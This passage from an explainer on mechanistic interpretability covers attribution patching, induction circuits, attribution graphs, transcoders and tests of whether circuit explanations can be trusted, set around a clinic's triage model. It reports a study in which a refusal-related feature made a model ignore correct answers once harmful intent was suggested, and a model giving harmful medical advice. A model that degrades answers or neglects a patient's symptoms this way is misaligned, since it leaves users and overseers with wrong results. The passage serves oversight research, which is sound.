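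The estimate assumes that M keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the replacement value. The earlier "overdose" neuron, max(0, a + b − 1), shows how this assumption can be false. Suppose "large number of tablets" has strength a = 1 and "painkiller" has strength b = 0.5, so the neuron outputs 0.5. Its gradient with respect to a is 1, so the estimated effect of reducing a to 0 is a drop of 1. The real drop is only 0.5, because the neuron's output can't go below zero.

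Syed and colleagues found errors of this kind in the code documentation model. Their estimates were typically about twice as large as the effects they measured by actual patching, and explained only 27% of the variation in those effects. The method also fails when the gradient is zero. This always happens if M is the difference from the model's normal output, because that difference is already at its minimum. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes an improvement that averages the gradient at several points between the two values, usually five to ten. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the interval and 0 for the rest, so averaging over many points gives an estimate close to the correct 0.5.

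Edge attribution patching makes rough estimates, but it only needs to rank the important connections near the top. On two of three tasks, it matched the circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did, though Syed and colleagues acknowledge that those circuits are an imperfect standard. They recommend using edge attribution patching first to discard most connections, then running ACDC on the rest.

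### The induction circuit

One of the best-understood circuits continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", a model with this circuit predicts "ley". Suppose the tokens include "Durs" and "ley". The circuit then works in two steps:

1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of the first "ley" now holds the information that "Durs" came just before.
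2. In a later layer, an "induction head" at the second "Durs" sends out a query for positions that came just after "Durs". The key at "ley" matches, so the head gives that position a large weight and copies "ley" forward, which raises its score as the next token.

This account specifies an intermediate variable (the token before each position), an order (the copying must come before the search) and a rule (find the match, then copy what is there). It therefore makes predictions that a claim about use would not. For example, a researcher can use path patching to replace only what the previous-token head sends from the first "ley" to the induction head, using values from a run in which a different token came before "ley". If the account is correct, the induction head should then stop finding "ley", although the word is still in the text and both heads are still working.

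Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a two-layer, attention-only model with 305 connections. ACDC recovered a previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second, all of which earlier researchers had identified. Barez and colleagues report that removing induction heads from models of this kind makes them worse at learning from earlier text. Induction heads also appear suddenly during training, just as that ability improves sharply. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models, but the principle seems to be the same.

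The rule also applies to untested text. If a patient misspells an unusual drug name and the model later has to write it, an induction circuit will make the same misspelling more likely. An overseer who knew only that certain heads mattered for names would have no reason to expect this.

### From parts to concepts

ACDC produced a diagram of the heads and connections in the induction circuit, but this explanation came from people who had already worked out what those heads do. Conmy and colleagues leave interpreting a circuit's parts as a later step. For the prompts about years, for example, researchers had to work out themselves that early parts respond to "17" and later ones raise the scores of larger numbers.

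In another case, ACDC traced how GPT-2 Small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". Information travels from the name to the word "is", then to the end of the sentence. Researchers then checked that the heads involved attend to those words in normal runs. Conmy and colleagues conclude from the position of two MLPs in the circuit, at the name, that they must identify the gender. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how those MLPs get from "Dave" to "he".

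A part can also have more than one function. In the code documentation model, one head does different things at different positions in the text, and ACDC couldn't show this because the researchers had treated each head as a single unit. Most circuits of this kind are also based on averages over many prompts, so they describe how a model usually performs a task and may not explain how it handled the one message the nurse wants to know about.

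*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though this is "not very useful". The nurse can't check "head 6 in layer 9 feeds the MLP in layer 10" against what the patient wrote, but could check "the model found a danger sign but wrongly classified it as treated". To produce the second kind of explanation, someone has to either propose what each part of the circuit represents and test the proposal with swaps, or build the circuit from features that already have readable labels.

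## Tracing one decision with attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model reached one output on one input. Its nodes are mostly features with readable labels, and its edges show how strongly each feature increased or decreased the activation of others. For the paracetamol message, a graph might show "large number of tablets" and "painkiller" activating "overdose", which raises the score for "urgent", while the routine request about back pain has a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

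*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic make these graphs. They build a more readable stand-in for the model, trace the stand-in's computation, and then test the result on the original model.

### Imitating the MLPs

An SAE can list the features present before and after an MLP, but it doesn't show how the MLP got from one list to the other. A transcoder imitates the MLP itself. It reads the same residual stream h and predicts the update that the MLP will add:

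z = JumpReLU(W_enc h)

predicted update = W_dec z

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. As in an SAE, z holds each feature's strength, and training keeps only a few features active at once. A feature's row in W_enc is the pattern it responds to, and its column in W_dec is what it adds to the residual stream.

Using a separate transcoder for each layer can produce long, repetitive graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues got a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. They therefore prefer a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. It replaced the whole path with features in layer 1. But if the original model does build up "Copenhagen" over several layers, the graph hides this.

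Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

### From a rough imitation to an exact match

A replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test excluded cases where the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text. Even so, a replacement model that often chooses a different token can't explain a particular decision by the original.

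The researchers therefore adjust the replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, measure how far each predicted update was from the real one, and add the difference back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, meaning that every head keeps the weights it assigned in the original run. (They do the same for a rescaling step called normalisation.)

The adjusted version has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this no matter how poor the transcoder is, so the match isn't evidence that the two work the same way.

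Researchers can trace a decision because they freeze the attention weights. Everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is then addition and multiplication by known numbers, so they can divide a feature's input exactly among its sources.

### One edge in numbers

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight measures how much one unit of s adds to the input of t along all the direct routes between them. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and the source s is "large number of tablets", active at the word "20" in layer 3. For each unit of strength, s writes (1, 0) in layer 3 and (1, 1) in layer 4, for a total of (2, 1). In layer 5, an attention head at the end of the message gives "20" an attention weight of 0.5. If the head makes no other change to what it copies, it adds (1, 0.5) at the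 end of the message.

The target is "overdose", which reads from layer 5 at the end of the message and responds to the pattern (1, 2). The weight is the dot product, 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If the source has a strength of 1.5, the edge is 1.5 × 2 = 3.

"Overdose" also has other sources:

| Source | Strength | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Large number of tablets" | 1.5 | 2 | +3 |
| "Painkiller" | 1 | 2 | +2 |
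| "Routine back pain" | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Error terms | – | – | +0.5 |

The edges add up to 4.5. If the threshold for "overdose" is 2, the feature is active with a strength of 4.5. Removing "large number of tablets" would reduce the input to 1.5 and switch the feature off, while removing "painkiller" would reduce it to 2.5 and leave the feature on. An edge is therefore a source's exact share of the input on this message, but it doesn't directly give the effect of removing that source.

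### Making the graph readable

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore each edge's sign and convert its size to a share of the total input to the node it points to. The sizes of the edges in the table add up to 6.5, so "large number of tablets" provides 3/6.5, or 46%, of the input to "overdose". If "overdose" provides half of the input to the output "urgent", the influence of "large number of tablets" along this path is 0.46 × 0.5, or 23%. A node's total influence on the output is the sum of its influence along every path to the output.

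By default, the researchers keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what is left. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. One graph still had 55 nodes after pruning, and many have hundreds.

People then group nodes that play the same role on this prompt into supernodes. In a prompt asking for an acronym, for example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but none of their methods could make all the groupings they needed.

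The attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in that model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It may have first identified the state as Texas, or relied on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

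The graph contained both a two-step route and a shortcut. On the two-step route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated features for saying a capital. Together these activated "say Austin". The shortcut didn't depend on the intermediate step.

The researchers then inhibited each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" stopped the model from completing the sentence with a capital.

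In the most convincing test, the researchers took the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and inhibited the "Texas" features. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. We would expect this if the model used an intermediate variable for the state, and it would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

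### A medical diagnosis

The same study includes a case closer to the nurse's work. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. When the model was asked for one other symptom to check for, its most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that is not named in the prompt.

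In the graph, features for the patient's condition activated a group of preeclampsia features, which activated features for other symptoms of preeclampsia. Pregnancy had the most influence on the preeclampsia group, followed by blood pressure. The model also activated features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a reasonable alternative diagnosis.

When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, the features for its symptoms switched off too. The model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which is common in the alternative disorders. This supports the claim that the model chose its question because of preeclampsia. The experiment doesn't test whether pregnancy mattered more than blood pressure. Researchers could check that by changing each fact in the prompt and measuring the preeclampsia features.

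Another medical graph was harder to interpret. A man had fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The breathlessness and swelling fed into features for heart failure, as a doctor would expect. But features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also contributed to the suggestion, and each listed symptom influenced them weakly at most. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses. They stress that these are simple textbook cases and that interpretability tools aren't advanced enough to replace medical experts.

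### How often a graph is informative

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. This is a rough impression, not a measured success rate, and they chose the published cases from their successes. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model was doing.

The failures may also be most common where an overseer most needs help. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request that was written in scrambled letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't see what had led to the refusal. Transcoders probably perform badly on text as unusual as this prompt. A patient's message full of misspellings might cause the same problem.

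### The gap left by frozen attention

Attribution graphs freeze attention patterns, so they don't explain why each head attended where it did. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model was asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph showed that it answered "B" because heads had copied information from option B. It didn't show how those heads picked out that option, so the model's choice remained unexplained.

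Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this. Since a head's score is the dot product of a query and a key, using SAEs to break down the residual stream at both positions into features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features:

contribution of a pair = (strength of query feature) × (strength of key feature) × (how well the head matches them)

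Bias and error terms make up the rest. In the multiple-choice example, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B, especially when the context required a multiple-choice answer. The researchers confirmed this by weakening those features on B and adding them to another option, which changed the model's choice. They couldn't trace in detail how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error terms hid part of that step.

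### When a harmful request changes the answer

A study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used this approach to explain a failure that a graph with frozen attention would have missed. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions that the researchers wrote. When they added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user planned to use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

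The researchers considered three explanations:

- **The model no longer recognised the correct answer.** This was usually not the case. In about 93% of questions, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one.
- **The heads selected the correct option, but a later step reversed the choice.** The heads' attention patterns ruled this out, because they often favoured the wrong option.
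- **Something prevented the heads from finding the correct option.** The evidence supported this explanation.

The interference came mainly from a "refuse-and-redirect" feature, which is usually active when the model refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative. When this feature was on the query side and "harm detection" features were on the key side, their interaction lowered the attention score. In one typical head, this effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. Attention to the two options became about equal, and the wrong one often came out slightly ahead. This fits the accuracy of 48.1%, which is about what guessing would give, whereas a model that reliably chose the wrong answer would have scored close to zero.

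Steering against the refuse-and-redirect feature restored accuracy to 93%. Steering only on the query side of some middle-layer attention heads worked equally well, which is good evidence that the feature acted through attention.

The explanation is still incomplete. If harm detection lowers attention to the correct option, weakening harm detection on that option should restore the correct answer, but this didn't work consistently. Adding harm detection to the wrong option, however, raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over several features and layers. They also found that error terms interacted with the refusal feature in ways they don't yet understand, and they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

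The finding most relevant to the clinic, reported briefly at the end, is that a feature for users listing medical symptoms also interacted negatively with refuse-and-redirect. When someone describes symptoms and asks for a diagnosis, the model typically refuses and recommends a doctor, and by default it doesn't attend to the words for the symptoms. If a triage model did the same, it might recognise the symptoms but not use them in choosing the mark. An overseer would see only a wrong mark, and a graph with frozen attention wouldn't explain it.

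### Circuits made of neurons

Training transcoders requires a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. The features are also imperfect, which is why the graphs need error terms. Arora and colleagues avoid both problems by tracing the model's own neurons.

Earlier researchers had often concluded that circuits made of neurons were too large to be useful. Arora and colleagues found that this was partly because those researchers had measured the MLP's final output instead of the longer list of neurons inside it. Using the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A more accurate way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap between neuron circuits and circuits made of SAE features. The method needs one backward pass instead of ten.

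In a test on verb agreement, fixing all but about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's neurons at their average values left the model's preference for the right verb almost intact. Fixing only those roughly 200 neurons, which make up the circuit, removed nearly all of the preference.

They also traced the Dallas question in a version of Llama trained for chat. The method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 of them with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups matching the ones Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model with different units. Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

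Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders gave better graphs than neurons, but they included only neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold. Arora and colleagues object that this isn't a fair test of tracing with neurons, and they seem right, since a weakly active neuron can still have a large effect. Neurons also have a clear advantage for an overseer, who doesn't have to ask whether a separately trained dictionary missed something. Their main disadvantage is that a fairly complete circuit has too many of them for a person to interpret easily. The Texas diagram, for example, leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons.

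### Labelling graphs automatically

In 2026, two teams automated the grouping and labelling that people had done by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by the four researchers who traced the neuron circuits, describes each neuron with two lists. One records how much each input word contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other records how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next word. A program groups neurons that are similar on both lists, and a language model writes a description of each group.

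A second model checks the descriptions as it would SAE labels. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real numbers in the lists. On eight groups from the Texas circuit, the automatic descriptions scored about the same as an expert's for inputs (0.774 against 0.779) and higher for outputs (0.812 against 0.648). The comparison favours the automatic method because it used the best of 20 attempts.

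ADAG ran from start to finish without human help and recovered a sensible circuit for the Dallas question. Llama initially gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group associated with capital cities made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%.

The researchers also used ADAG to study prompts that sometimes led Llama to give harmful medical advice. They found that changing the strength of certain groups of neurons made such advice much more or less common. But a group's label wasn't always a reliable guide to its effect. One label suggested that the group steered the model away from unsafe advice, so an overseer who relied on the label would have expected harmful answers to become more common with the group switched off. Instead, switching the group off eliminated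 them.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method. The language model GPT-5 mini labels each feature in the usual way, then sorts the labels into groups. On 15 graphs from Google's Gemma-2-2B, its groups scored as well as human-made groups or slightly better on tests of whether a group's members belong together. The tests don't measure whether a group corresponds to a real step in the computation.

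A set of 100 questions like the one about Dallas provides better evidence. The pipeline found a group for the unstated state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing these groups generally made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. On arithmetic, though, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure researchers already knew about.

Annotating a graph this way costs about 5 to 60 cents, depending on its size, whereas a researcher would need one to two hours, so it becomes possible to search through many graphs. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences and had another model pick 10 for people to review, two of which proved interesting. In one, the model continued a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" with "Fork". River features were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write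 "Fork of the Flathead River", so it had apparently planned to name a river.

### What an overseer could read from a graph

If the nurse escalated the paracetamol message, a graph could help the developers find out whether the "overdose" feature was missing or outweighed. If the feature is in the graph, with an edge that raises "urgent", it was probably outweighed. The developers could then strengthen the feature and see whether the mark changes.

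If "overdose" isn't in the graph, the conclusion is much less certain. The model may not have recognised the overdose, the transcoder may have failed to capture that recognition, leaving the information in an error term, or pruning may have removed the feature. Graphs also normally include only active features, so they don't show what prevented a feature from activating. Comparing two prompts can help. Lindsey and colleagues did this to find out why the model says it doesn't know which sport "Michael Batkin" plays. Their graph for Michael Jordan showed that features for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features, which are otherwise active by default. The clinic's developers could similarly trace a second message in which the patient uses the word "overdose" and look for features that are active in only one of the graphs.

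Reading a graph takes training. Lindsey and colleagues write that an experienced person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting experiments to check it. Experts still make mistakes. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues first labelled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the label because they could test the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. The same exhaustive test is impossible for a feature that responds to descriptions of an overdose, because nobody can list every way a patient might describe one.

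A reader of medical graphs would need to understand both the method and the medicine, and have access to the model's activations. Tracing 100 messages a night, at one to two hours each, would take 100 to 200 hours. Automatic labelling could cut most of that time, but somebody would still have to check any explanation that affected a patient's care. For now, tracing is more practical for investigating the few cases that a nurse escalates than for checking every mark.

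## When a traced explanation can be trusted

An attribution graph for the paracetamol message might show that the model recognised an overdose but gave more weight to the request about back pain. Before the clinic's developers act on this, they need to know how reliable it is. Barez and colleagues propose a framework with five dimensions for judging such explanations:

| Dimension | What it measures | In the clinic |
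|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance given to each part matches the effect of changing it | Removing a concept ranked as important changes the lead a lot |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for | The named concepts account for most of the lead, on most messages |
| Stability | Whether the explanation survives changes that shouldn't matter | Rewording the message gives the same grounds |
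| Causal validity | Whether the named parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Without them the mark changes, and with them alone it doesn't |
| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation | A nurse who has read it predicts the model's next marks better |

In the broad sense, an explanation is "faithful" if it matches what the model did. In many papers on circuits, the word has a narrower meaning, closer to sufficiency, which is how much of the behaviour a circuit reproduces on its own.

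### Necessary, sufficient and still wrong

Barez and colleagues define necessity and sufficiency as ratios:

necessity = 1 − (behaviour with the named parts replaced / normal behaviour)

sufficiency = behaviour with everything else replaced / normal behaviour

In the clinic example, we can measure the behaviour by how far the lead rises above −2, its value for a harmless message from the south. Suppose a northern patient is in danger, and two models both mark the message "urgent" with a lead of +2. The "either" model, described earlier, marks a message "urgent" if the patient is in danger or has a northern postcode, while the "both" model requires both conditions.

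| Explanation | "Either" model: necessity | "Either" model: sufficiency | "Both" model: necessity | "Both" model: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Postcode | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Danger and postcode | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An auditor who tested only sufficiency would accept "danger" as the explanation for the "either" model and miss the postcode. In the last row, both models get perfect scores although they follow different rules, so these scores, like the earlier tests of use, can fail to distinguish one rule from another.

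Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy either. If a method misses the postcode in every rewording of the message, its explanation is stable but wrong.

### Where "60–80%" comes from

Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it "typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance". They don't define behavioural variance or cite a source for the figure, so it is best read as an informal estimate. The closest measure in their framework, unexplained variance, concerns activations rather than behaviour.

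In the usual statistical sense, the explained share would measure how closely the circuit's lead follows the model's lead over many messages:

explained share = 1 − (average squared error of the circuit's lead / variance of the model's lead)

Even with a well-defined explained share, two circuits that both score 78% can make very different errors. Suppose the model gives 100 of 1,000 messages a lead of +2 and the rest a lead of −2. A circuit that gets 980 leads exactly right and reverses the other 20 has an explained share of 78%. A circuit whose lead is off by 0.56 on every message has the same share, but its errors never change a mark. If the 20 reversed messages are the ones about overdoses, the first circuit fails on the cases that matter most.

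### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether the things an explanation treats as irrelevant really are. Researchers replace activations with ones from inputs that the explanation counts as equivalent, then check whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

Suppose someone claims that the "either" model uses only danger. Then it shouldn't matter whether a harmless message comes from the north or the south, so copying activations from a harmless northern message into the run on a harmless southern one should leave the mark at "routine". But the copied activations also encode the northern postcode, and the mark changes to "urgent", which refutes the claim. An interchange intervention instead changes something that should matter if the claim is true.

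Scrubbing can miss a false claim if the available messages don't include the cases that would expose it. None of the harmless messages in the clinic's original audit came from the north, so the false claim would pass on those 200 messages.

### Comparing methods on MIB

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares interpretability methods on shared tasks. One track tests how well they find circuits, and the other tests how well they locate a program's variables in the activations. The circuit track has 12 combinations of model and task, drawn from four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and tasks such as arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and working out which person in a sentence receives something.

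For each circuit, the benchmark replaces everything outside it with activations from a contrasting input and measures how much of the model's lead for the right answer survives:

faithfulness = (lead with the circuit intact − lead with everything replaced) / (normal lead − lead with everything replaced)

It repeats this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. The main score, CPR, is the area under the resulting curve. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1.

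*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reported the top score in September 2026, an average of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit may favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. Suppose some parts of a model add 6 to the right answer's lead, others subtract 4, and the lead would be 0 if every part were replaced. The whole model's lead is 2, but a circuit with only the helpful parts has a lead of 6, so its faithfulness is 6/2 = 3. This circuit would score well on the benchmark, but it would give an overseer an explanation that omits everything that counted against the decision.

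Arora and colleagues acknowledge that values far above 1 at some circuit sizes can hide values below 1 at others, and that even a random ranking of parts scores about 0.25, because large circuits contain nearly the whole model. A second measure, CMD, penalises values above 1 as well as below it. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that a single run of their method beat the released Matryoshka circuits on CMD. The score of 5.6 is good evidence that the Matryoshka method finds parts that promote the right answer, but weaker evidence that its circuits behave like the model.

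In the benchmark's first results on the variables track, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the activations' ordinary dimensions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial gains from non-linear methods in a competition on the same benchmark. Those gains need careful checking, since Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough mapping can find a program even in an untrained network. On the circuit track, combining several methods and discarding parts with unstable effects worked particularly well.

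### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results in AI, where probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

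The paper also proposes a remedy, which is to run the same method on many randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (number of random copies + 1)

A small p means random networks rarely do as well as the real one. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

In one experiment, researchers used 1,000 sentences to train linear probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, both on BERT's activations and on those of 100 randomized copies of BERT. Probes on every layer of the real model did much better than guessing, but they weren't statistically distinguishable from probes on the randomized copies at any layer. This is probably because even a random network gives each word its own list of numbers, so a probe can learn to associate "awful" with negative reviews. When the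 probes were trained to identify parts of speech instead, only those on BERT's middle layers did statistically better than probes on the randomized copies.

Another probe, which predicted the coordinates of places from Pythia 160M's representations of their names, passed the test. It explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates from the word embeddings alone, and about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. It did clearly better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones, so training had added some information about geography.

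These experiments tested probes, not circuits, and the paper calls comparison with random networks "a low bar". Passing it rules out only one alternative explanation. Researchers can rule out others by randomising a single block of layers, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained copy. For the clinic's model, the most useful comparison may be with a specific rival explanation, such as that the model relies on the postcode.

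### Circuits that change with the examples

An explanation that describes the model shouldn't depend much on which examples the researcher used. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested this with edge attribution patching and its variants on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. It compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. It also measured how often a circuit's answer differed from the model's.

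| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Circuit's answer differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompts | 0.80 | 15% |
| New prompts from a broader collection | 0.79 | 30% |
| Random resampling of the same prompts | 0.56 | 44% |

If two circuits have 100 connections each, they share about 89 at an index of 0.80 and about 72 at 0.56. Paraphrasing therefore changed the circuits, but much less than resampling did.

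The researcher's settings mattered even more. On one task, two circuits for the same Llama model, with 10 and 28 connections, shared only three, for an index of 0.086. On another task, the circuits shared one connection out of 14, for an index of 0.071. But those circuits disagreed with the model on about 70% of prompts. They were poor explanations, so their low overlap is little evidence about the stability of good ones.

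Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of GPT-2 Small's connections exactly, a connection's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. The faster estimate added further noise. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee instead of a measurement. They run any circuit-finding method many times on random subsets of the examples and count how often it selects each part. They keep parts that nearly every run selects, exclude those that nearly every run rejects, and make no decision about the rest. They prove, up to a small chance of sampling error, that their decisions would stay the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements of examples,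 where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

Here τ is the share of runs that must agree, and p is the chance of dropping each example from a run. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the guarantee covers any five changes. The certified circuits were also smaller and often more accurate. On GPT-2 Small, they had up to 80% fewer connections with equal or better accuracy.

The guarantee covers changes to the examples but not to the settings, and it doesn't rule out an error that all the examples share. In the clinic's audit, a method that confused postcode with danger could make the same mistake on nearly every subset and so have it certified.

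### Several circuits for one behaviour

Two different circuits can support the same explanation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which a model reads "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with "D". They used words ranging from rare to common and ran each search three times. The circuits had noticeably different connections, but a circuit found with rare words generally worked on common ones too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between rare and common words also left the behaviour intact.

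Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorised answer after another. The tests correctly found two mechanisms. The researchers conclude that a search for circuits may return one of many interchangeable sets of connections. This partly answers the worry about instability, at least for simple copying, but they didn't look for differences between text positions or between features within a part of the model.

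They also found that a common way of testing circuits is too lenient. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of each part in the circuit, including those the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

The clinic's case is more serious because the competing explanations make different predictions on other messages. On the 200 audited messages, "danger", "postcode" and "danger or postcode" all reproduce the "either" model's marks perfectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses a model of this form. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out only "danger or postcode", which is the correct one. No rule that treats the two concepts alike can then choose between "danger" and "postcode".

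Two more experiments can show which explanation is right. If a researcher takes a harmless southern message and changes only the postcode inside the model, the mark becomes "urgent", which rules out "danger" alone. Adding only danger also changes the mark to "urgent", which rules out "postcode" alone. Until someone has run both tests, the auditors should report all three explanations.

### Backup parts

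In the "either" model, both grounds are active at once. A backup can be harder to notice because it may do little until something else fails. Suppose one attention head detects danger and adds 4 to the lead, while a second adds 4 only if the first adds nothing. Removing the first head leaves the lead unchanged, so an ordinary test measures its effect as 0, even though it added the 4 on this message.

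Vaidyanathan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bottle and two rock throwers. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Similarly, GPT-2 Small has heads that copy a person's name to the end of a sentence, and backup heads that take over when researchers disable the main ones. The usual test measured an effect of 0.14 for the main heads and 0.74 for the backups, the reverse of their real importance.

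The researchers hold some later parts at their normal values during the test so that those parts can't compensate. In the two-head example, holding the second head at 0 reveals the first head's full effect of 4. In GPT-2 Small, the main heads' effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60. Since nobody knows in advance which parts are backups, the search method tests many sets of heads together while holding random selections of later heads fixed. On five tasks in each of three models, this method beat the faster estimates at finding heads whose removal disrupted the task without damaging other tasks, and it was at least as good as testing every head separately. The search covered only attention heads, so it could have missed backups in the MLPs.

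An overseer needs the results of both tests because they differ here. Holding the backup fixed shows what produced the mark on this message, and letting the backup respond shows whether the mark would have changed without the first head. The nurse might reasonably ask about either.

### Steps that a transcoder skips

Attribution graphs are also limited because they trace a replacement model instead of the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that training pushes the transcoders used to build many of these graphs to leave out intermediate steps.

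Training penalises a cross-layer transcoder's active features, but the penalty grows slowly as one feature writes to more layers. In a common version, the penalty for writing to nine layers with equal strength is only √9 = 3 times the penalty for writing to one, whereas nine separate features would incur 9 times the penalty. The penalty can therefore be lower when an early feature produces a later result directly than when the transcoder represents the steps in between.

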